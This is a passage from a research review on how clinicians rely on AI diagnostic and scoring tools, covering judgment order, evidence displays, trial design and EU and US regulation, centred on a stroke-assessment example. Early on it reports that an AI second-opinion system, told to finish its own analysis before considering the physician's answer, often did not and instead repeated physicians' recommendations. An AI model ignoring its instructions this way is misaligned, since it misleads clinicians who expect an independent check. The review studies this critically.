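The trial's unaided baseline of 75 per cent comes from the first answers of the physicians who then got a second opinion. Their rise to 82 per cent therefore includes any gain they would have made by rethinking the case without help. But they did revise their work, and their score for diagnosis and next steps went up in 52 cases and down in 12.

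The order affected the AI as well as the physicians. *From Tool to Teammate*, a preprint, reports that the system was instructed to complete its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input", but often didn't. Besides repeating the physicians' diagnoses, it recommended all of their next steps in 52 per cent of sampled cases when it had seen their answers, compared with 24 per cent when it hadn't. The obvious remedy is to withhold the physician's answer from the model until it has finished its analysis, since the instruction alone evidently wasn't enough.

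This may partly explain why the second opinion did worse on diagnosis and next steps. The trial can't show whether judging first protects physicians from errors, because Everett and colleagues didn't report results separately for right and wrong AI output. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, so an order that encouraged deference would have produced good scores.

### Why the order had different effects

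The four studies differ in almost everything except the question:

| | AI alone and clinicians alone | Typical time | Effect of judging first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 94% and about 90% accuracy | 2–3 minutes for 33 findings | Less agreement with the AI |
| Kraft and colleagues | Depends on the reference | 18–66 minutes per recording | Less undercounting, more time |
| Huang and colleagues | 57% and 35% right | About 6 minutes per case, unaided | More agreement with the AI |
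| Everett and colleagues | 87% and 75% of points | About 11 minutes per case | Similar overall scores |

The sharpest conflict is between the radiologists, who hardly changed their assessments after judging first, and the specialists in rare diseases, who changed theirs a lot. The AI's accuracy advantage over its users probably explains some of this difference. PULSE was far more accurate than the junior specialists, so they had good reason to follow it. The radiology AI was also somewhat more accurate than its users by the study's reference standard, but several radiologists thought it was often wrong.

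The kind of advice matters too. A physician who reads the name of a disease they hadn't considered can check whether it fits the case, but a radiologist who has just decided that a shadow isn't there learns only that the AI disagrees. The radiologists were also making a judgement every four or five seconds, so reconsidering one must have seemed a poor use of time.

Lee and Chew's therapists graded every movement from the video before they saw a score, and wrong scores still made them less accurate. We might have expected them to keep their first grades, because grading an arm movement resembles the X-ray task more than the rare-disease task. It is a quick visual judgement, and the tool supplies no medical knowledge that the therapist lacks. A first judgement may reduce deference without removing it, which would also fit Xu and colleagues' finding that physicians given written explanations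 deferred more when the AI's output came first.

No version of the procedure helps with false confirmation, because the clinician still sees a recommendation that may match their own mistake.

### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Miller's proposal, "evaluative AI", removes the recommendation. The clinician names the hypotheses they are considering, and the tool shows the evidence for and against each one. The clinician's judgement still comes first, but it is a set of possibilities to test, and the tool gives no recommendation that could confirm it.

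One way to build such a display is to ask how much more common a measurement is under one hypothesis than under another:

weight of evidence = log₂ (share of 2s with this measurement / share of 1s with this measurement)

A positive weight favours a 2 and a negative weight favours a 1. Because the weights are logarithms, they can be added together, and each whole unit doubles or halves the odds. The developer estimates the shares from movements that a therapist has already graded.

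Consider a therapist who is hesitating between a 1 and a 2 for range of motion. With invented figures, the display might contain:

| Measurement | Share of 2s | Share of 1s | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow bends through a wide range | 60% | 50% | +0.3 for a 2 |
| Upper arm rises well forward | 45% | 30% | +0.6 for a 2 |
| Wrist stops 6 cm from the mouth | 10% | 40% | 2.0 for a 1 |

A therapist who leans towards a 2 sees two facts that support it, but also sees that the strongest evidence is against it and knows what to check. They can replay the last second of the video and look for the gap between the wrist and the lips. If there is a gap, the grade is probably a 1. If the wrist touches the lips, the camera's measurement was wrong, and the therapist can disregard the only evidence against a 2.

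This design's main advantage over the displays in earlier sections is showing that the wrist counted against the score of 2. An ordinary feature list could have left out the wrist, or included it without making that clear.

The weights here add up to about -1.2, which would cut the odds of a grade of 2 by more than half, but the sum is correct only if the measurements are independent among movements with the same grade. They aren't, because a bent elbow usually brings the wrist closer to the mouth. The developer can correct for this by calculating the wrist's weight among movements with a similar elbow bend. That takes more data, and in a dataset of 15 stroke survivors, "10 per cent of 2s" might already describe only one or two people.

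Hiding the recommendation is also difficult. The therapist can see that one large weight outweighs two small ones, so the table nearly reveals the recommended 1. A therapist already set on a 2 could still ignore the third row and treat the first two as support, much as the sleep scorers accepted the AI's additions and left their own marks unchanged.

### What people do with evidence they can open

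The four experiments on judgment order all gave clinicians a recommendation, so they don't test this design. Spitzer and colleagues' lists of five diagnoses came closer to it and did badly, but those lists still began with the AI's top diagnosis.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a non-clinical experiment on how people use evidence when it is one click away. In it, 208 online participants assessed eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate the energy it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave a percentage for its certainty, and participants could open the two documents behind the verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no real explanation.

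| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict, and the gap in use between right and wrong verdicts was 37 to 39 points in every group. But participants with an explanation were much less likely to open all the documents, just as therapists in the 2020 stroke study played the video less once they had the analysis.

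Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence enabled people to assess the AI successfully. That may be right, but the experiment had no comparison group without access. Every participant also saw the AI's verdict, which evaluative AI would withhold. It is encouraging that nearly all participants opened at least one document, whereas in earlier studies few people followed links to outside sources. Clinicians may be more willing to check a score if the relevant second of video is already on the screen.

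Some participants also judged the evidence by its appearance. They put more trust in documents that contained statistics, even though the researchers had removed the names of the sources and participants couldn't tell where the numbers came from. A column of weights given to one decimal place could have the same effect on a therapist.

### The cost of withholding the prediction

Critics of evaluative AI can object that it takes time and discards the tool's most useful output. The concern about time is valid. In the sleep study, the transparent version doubled the median time when scorers had the AI from the start, even though they could work from its suggestions. A therapist who has to name hypotheses and weigh the evidence for each would probably need even longer.

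Losing the tool's own predictions could matter more. Across the 82 cases of rare disease, PULSE listed 270 different diseases, and the junior specialists listed an average of 198. In one case, PULSE found Liddle syndrome, a rare inherited cause of high blood pressure, but residents failed to list it. A tool that only answers questions about the hypotheses a physician names would not have shown it to them.

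Defenders can reply that a tool may add hypotheses without ranking them, so the physician would see "Liddle syndrome" as one more possibility, with the findings for and against it. The difficulty doesn't arise on a scale of 0, 1 and 2, because the display can cover all three grades. A clinic could save time by using the full display only for movements on which the therapist hesitates, but the therapist's confident mistakes would then go unexamined.

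This reply is persuasive for the stroke tool, where the therapist can check the evidence against a video and is often about as reliable as the model. It is less persuasive when the AI is much more accurate than its user. Without help, the residents in Huang and colleagues' study were right on fewer than a quarter of rare cases. A resident at that level would miss many correct diagnoses by working only from the evidence, and may not know enough to weigh it.

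## What a clinical tool should show and how it should be tested

The stroke tool is about as reliable as the therapists who use it. The experiments suggest a fairly specific design for a tool like that, but nobody has tested the whole design, and each part takes time or creates a new risk. An invented assessment shows how the parts would work together.

### One stroke assessment

A woman who had a stroke four months ago raises her affected arm towards her mouth while a depth camera records her. The therapist enters a 2 for range of motion and a 2 for compensation, meaning that her wrist reached her mouth and she did not move other joints to compensate. The tool, which hides its own scores until the therapist has entered both, then displays a 2 for range of motion and a 1 for compensation.

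Delaying the score should make therapists less likely to defer to it, and it leaves a record of what they thought unaided. It also takes time, and therapists will probably miss some errors that they would have corrected if they had seen the score first. If the tool were much more accurate than the staff, a clinic might reasonably show the score first.

Beside the compensation score, the therapist sees these measurements:

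| Measurement | Affected arm | Unaffected arm | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk leans forward | 9 cm | 3 cm | 1 |
| Shoulder rises | 2 cm | 2 cm | 2 |
| Head moves forward | 3 cm | 2 cm | Neither |

The tool lists the same measurements for every patient, because the features that most affected the score would nearly always support it. But a fixed list can leave out a patient's unusual way of compensating. It can also include measurements that hardly affected the score, so the screen has to mark those.

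Many therapists already compare the affected arm with the unaffected one, but a tool needs a second recording to do this, and the comparison can mislead if the other arm also moves abnormally.

The trunk measurement is evidence against the therapist's score of 2, and the shoulder measurement is evidence against the tool's score of 1. Showing both gives the therapist something to check whichever score they prefer. However, nearly every movement will have some measurement that counts against its score, even when the score is right. Therapists who see weak contrary evidence beside every right score may start rejecting right scores or stop reading the evidence. The developer could show contrary evidence only when it exceeds a certain strength, but this risks hiding a weak clue that mattered.

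Each measurement links to the moment in the video when it was largest. The therapist plays the clip for the trunk, sees the patient lean forward and changes the compensation grade to 1. This link is probably the most useful part of the display, because the video doesn't depend on the software's estimates of where the joints were.

The tool expresses its uncertainty as a count. For example, it might report that it scored 50 movements by new patients as 1 with similar confidence, and that the reference therapist agreed on 38 of them. Therapists can understand this more easily than a confidence score on an unfamiliar scale. The count also shows how much data the developer had. If the 50 movements were independent, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 86 per cent. The range would usually be wider if they included, say, ten repetitions by one patient, because those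 are not independent. With only 15 stroke survivors, a developer couldn't produce trustworthy counts for each grade and level of confidence.

### When the therapist and the tool agree

For range of motion, both grades are 2, so an ordinary interface would let the therapist move on. But suppose the wrist stopped 5 centimetres short. The therapist, standing behind the patient, didn't see the gap. The camera lost track of the wrist near the end, and the software estimated a position close to the mouth.

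The software can detect that the camera lost sight of the wrist, but not that its guess was wrong. It therefore replays the last half-second, with a note that it estimated the wrist's position in 9 of the 15 frames. The therapist sees the gap and changes the grade to 1.

This check takes a few seconds, but it finds only the shared mistakes that come with a detectable recording problem. To look for others, the clinic can send a random tenth of the agreed movements to a second therapist who sees neither grade. Suppose a therapist and the tool agree on 80 of 100 movements and are both wrong on 15 of those. The second therapist would grade 8 movements, which would take about ten minutes at the pace of the 2020 stroke study, and would typically find one or two of the mistakes. Over time, the clinic could use these results to estimate how common shared mistakes are, but most of the mistakes would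 go uncorrected.

*MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026), a conceptual paper without new data, describes a related risk that clinicians may treat a low-risk result, or the absence of an alert, as evidence that the patient is safe. A compensation score of 2, which means that the tool found nothing wrong, could reassure a therapist in this way. Karraz and Shahin argue that asking clinicians to judge first can't prevent this, because no alert appears to trigger the request. That is true of a tool that asks only about the cases it flags. A tool can instead ask for the therapist's judgment before showing every score, although the score can still reassure a therapist who has made the same mistake as the tool.

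The software should record the therapist's first and final grades, the AI score and its confidence, the model version, the evidence on the screen and the clips the therapist played. It should do this even when the therapist and the AI agree. Karraz and Shahin point out that when a clinician misses a diagnosis after a reassuring AI result, the incident report will show only the clinician's omission.

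These records don't show which grades were right, so the clinic also needs reference grades for a sample. If managers use the records to judge staff, therapists may play every clip without watching it. A clinic could reduce that risk by letting only the people who evaluate the tool see the records.

### Why the share of wrong scores matters

Before a clinic adopts such a design, someone has to test it against a simpler one. The result can depend heavily on how many of the AI scores used in the test are wrong, as the break-even calculation for counterfactuals suggested.

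Suppose a developer compares a plain screen with one that adds a banner reading "This score may be wrong". The banner contains no information about the patient. It lowers acceptance by 15 percentage points for both right scores (from 90 to 75 per cent) and wrong ones (from 60 to 45 per cent). Suppose also that a therapist who rejects a wrong score always chooses the right grade.

| Correct decisions out of 100 | Plain screen | Screen with banner |
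|---|---|---|
| Test with 60 wrong scores | 60 | 63 |
| Clinic with 20 wrong scores | 80 | 71 |

In the test, therapists with the banner make 9 more correct decisions when the score is wrong and 6 fewer when it is right, a net gain of 3. In the clinic, they make 3 more when the score is wrong and 12 fewer when it is right, a net loss of 9. The developer would choose the banner based on the test, and therapists would then make more mistakes in the clinic.

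The obvious remedy is to include wrong scores at about the rate the clinic will see, but this makes the test much larger. Researchers would need about 170 wrong scores on each screen to detect fairly reliably a fall in acceptance of wrong scores from 60 to 45 per cent. If one score in five is wrong, that means about 850 scores per screen, and more in practice because decisions by the same therapist tend to be alike.

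A less demanding option is to include extra wrong scores, report how often therapists accept correct and wrong scores separately, and then use those two rates to calculate the result for the clinic's error rate. This is much better than reporting a single average. However, therapists who keep seeing errors may become more suspicious than they would be in the clinic.

### What to compare and report

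A useful test would have at least three groups. Every therapist would first grade each movement unaided. One group would then watch the video again without any AI, another would see the AI score alone, and a third would see the score with its evidence. The difference between the second and third groups would measure the effect of the evidence. The first group would show how many mistakes therapists correct just by looking twice. The earlier experiments on shared mistakes lacked this comparison.

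The report should give all four outcomes (right and wrong scores, each accepted or rejected) and split them by whether the therapist's first grade was right. Cases where the first grade matched the score need their own table, because an average over all cases can hide them. With three grades, researchers must also record whether a therapist who rejected a wrong score then chose the right grade.

One session isn't enough to show how therapists will use the tool after several months. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they keep using an algorithm. They divide the total effect into two parts:

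total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change when someone first uses the tool, and the habituation effect is the further change from continued use. If a stroke tool initially adds 8 correct grades per 100 but habituation reduces that gain by 5, the lasting gain is 3, while a one-day test would measure a gain closer to 8.

Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who lose the tool after using it with people who never had it. A negative result would mean therapists had become worse at grading unaided. To measure all of these effects, researchers would randomly assign some clinicians to have the tool throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop at different times. Splitting clinicians into many groups makes the estimates less precise, so a centre with seven therapists couldn't run such a trial alone.

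### When the final decision beats both judgements

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show which of these counts determine whether working together is worthwhile. They use the word synergy for final decisions that are more accurate than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. If clinicians never change an answer that the AI agrees with, synergy requires two things:

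right answers kept against a wrong AI > corrections refused from a right AI

corrections accepted from a right AI > right answers given up to a wrong AI

The final decisions are more accurate than the AI's when the first condition holds, and more accurate than the clinicians' first answers when the second holds.

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven clinical datasets, including knee scans, heart traces and endoscopy videos. Clinicians judged first in all seven. Some of the AI systems were simulated. They found synergy in three datasets. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and the first condition failed. The researchers call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI weakens people's ability to correct it.

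Their published counts suggest a different explanation. The table adds them up across the studies in each group.

| | Four studies without synergy | Three studies with synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept when the AI was wrong | 1,019 of 1,188 (86%) | 1,493 of 2,179 (69%) |
| Corrections accepted when the AI was right | 677 of 2,016 (34%) | 1,039 of 1,644 (63%) |
| Corrected when both were wrong at first | 9 of 1,082 (1%) | 307 of 1,619 (19%) |

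In the four studies without synergy, clinicians were good at resisting the AI's mistakes but fell short because they rejected two-thirds of its corrections. A display that made them more doubtful of the AI would probably have made their decisions worse. The table can't show why clinicians behaved differently, because the studies differ in many other ways and one large endoscopy study supplies most of the cases in the last column.

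The bottom row shows why cases where clinicians and the AI agreed need separate analysis. In the four studies without synergy, 99 per cent of the mistakes that clinicians shared with the AI remained. None of the studies had a group that reviewed the cases again without the AI, so the counts don't show how many of these mistakes remained because the AI agreed.

The same gap can make an AI look more helpful than it was. In the study of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, final decisions included 70 more correct answers than first judgements. But 37 of the 70 came from cases where the clinician's first judgement and the AI's answer were both right or both wrong. If each question had only two possible answers, the AI can't have suggested those corrections, and some of them may have come from a second look at the video.

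### Whether reliance is the right thing to measure

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers pay too much attention to trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. These measures assume that the clinician and the AI answer the same question and that the clinician then accepts or rejects the AI's answer. Clinical work often doesn't fit this pattern. A doctor may follow part of a recommendation, or a wrong diagnosis may prompt a test that turns out to help the patient. Clinicians may also use an explanation to justify a decision to a colleague, which is separate from accepting the score.

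Sivaraman and colleagues also doubt that laboratory results carry over to the clinic. Clinicians in a study may consider an AI's advice carefully, but in a hospital the same advice might appear after they have entered an order, when it is no longer useful.

A short position paper proposes that researchers first decide which behaviour they want to measure, then make the test as close as possible to real work. A radiologist, for example, would write a diagnosis in free text, as for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting one. Researchers would also measure the clinician's later tasks and final goals, and let clinicians explore working prototypes to find uses that nobody had planned. The paper doesn't test whether such evaluations lead to better tools.

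A defender of reliance measures can reply that the stroke tool and the therapist do answer the same question. Researchers can also measure partial reliance on a finer scale, using the weight of advice. If a wrong diagnosis sometimes leads to a useful test, they can count useful tests as well as needless ones.

Defining value more broadly also makes harm easier to overlook, because therapists may find a screen useful even when its scores mislead them. Patients' outcomes would be better evidence, but a slightly wrong grade may take months to affect recovery, which also depends on many other things.

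Sivaraman and colleagues are right that a grade isn't the therapist's final goal. Therapists use it to choose exercises and follow a patient's progress. A tool could give the wrong compensation score and still help if its chart drew attention to a forward lean that the therapist then treated. A test of the stroke tool should therefore also ask therapists to write an exercise plan, and have other therapists judge the plans without knowing who used the tool. This would supplement the reliance counts, and Sivaraman and colleagues also don't want to abandon reliance measures entirely.

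### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including many medical ones. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret and override its output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

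Article 14 doesn't yet apply to clinical tools. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. These products include medical devices, so the 2028 date would apply to a stroke tool if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment.

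A tool already on the market by that date doesn't have to meet the rules unless its design changes significantly. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation also softened a separate training duty, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

A 2016 US law excludes some decision-support software from the medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the law's four conditions for this exclusion. One is that the developer intends clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation. The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet this condition,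 because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review.

The stroke tool would probably count as a device however well it explained its scores, because another condition excludes software that analyses medical images or signals. The FDA counts ordinary images as medical if the software analyses them for a medical purpose, and even software that only takes measurements from an image is excluded. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides for an FDA webinar, gives software that examines near-infrared camera images for bleeding in the brain as an example of a device.

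### Whether the evidence supports these rules

The American exemption assumes that clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation are less likely to rely on it too much. The experiments only weakly support this. Heatmaps showing that a biased model used irrelevant information didn't adequately protect hospital clinicians from being misled by it, and physicians often gave up correct answers when a citation appeared to support the AI but didn't. The legal condition also concerns the developer's intent, so a developer could meet it without showing that clinicians catch any errors, although the FDA says that usability testing may be necessary in some cases.

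The FDA counts more than a list of features as the "basis" of a recommendation. It recommends telling clinicians which patients the data came from, how well the software performed in validation studies, and whether any of the current patient's data are missing or corrupted. A warning that the camera lost track of the wrist would fall into the last category. Such a warning may help more than feature evidence because it gives the therapist a specific reason to doubt the score, but the experiments on heatmaps and feature lists didn't test warnings of this kind.

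Article 14 relies partly on users' awareness of automation bias, which is unlikely to be enough. A language model's errors misled even physicians who had taken a course on AI. Being able to override a score doesn't help when the therapist and the tool make the same mistake, because therapists will override only scores they disagree with. The article also doesn't mention confirmation bias, and awareness of automation bias may do little to reduce it.

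*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in the Act. In practice, the developer can control what appears on the screen, but the clinic decides how many patients a therapist sees in a day. Even with a clear warning and a good display, therapists might accept wrong scores because they had no time to play the video.

A regulator could read Article 14 more strictly, since it requires systems that people can oversee "effectively". A warning about automation bias wouldn't then be enough, and the provider would need evidence that clinicians reject wrong scores without rejecting too many right ones. The Act already requires more for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Requiring this for every stroke assessment would double the work of therapists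 who already struggle to find time for one assessment. Having a second therapist grade a small sample without seeing the scores would take less time, and would also supply the reference grades that the clinic needs to monitor the tool.
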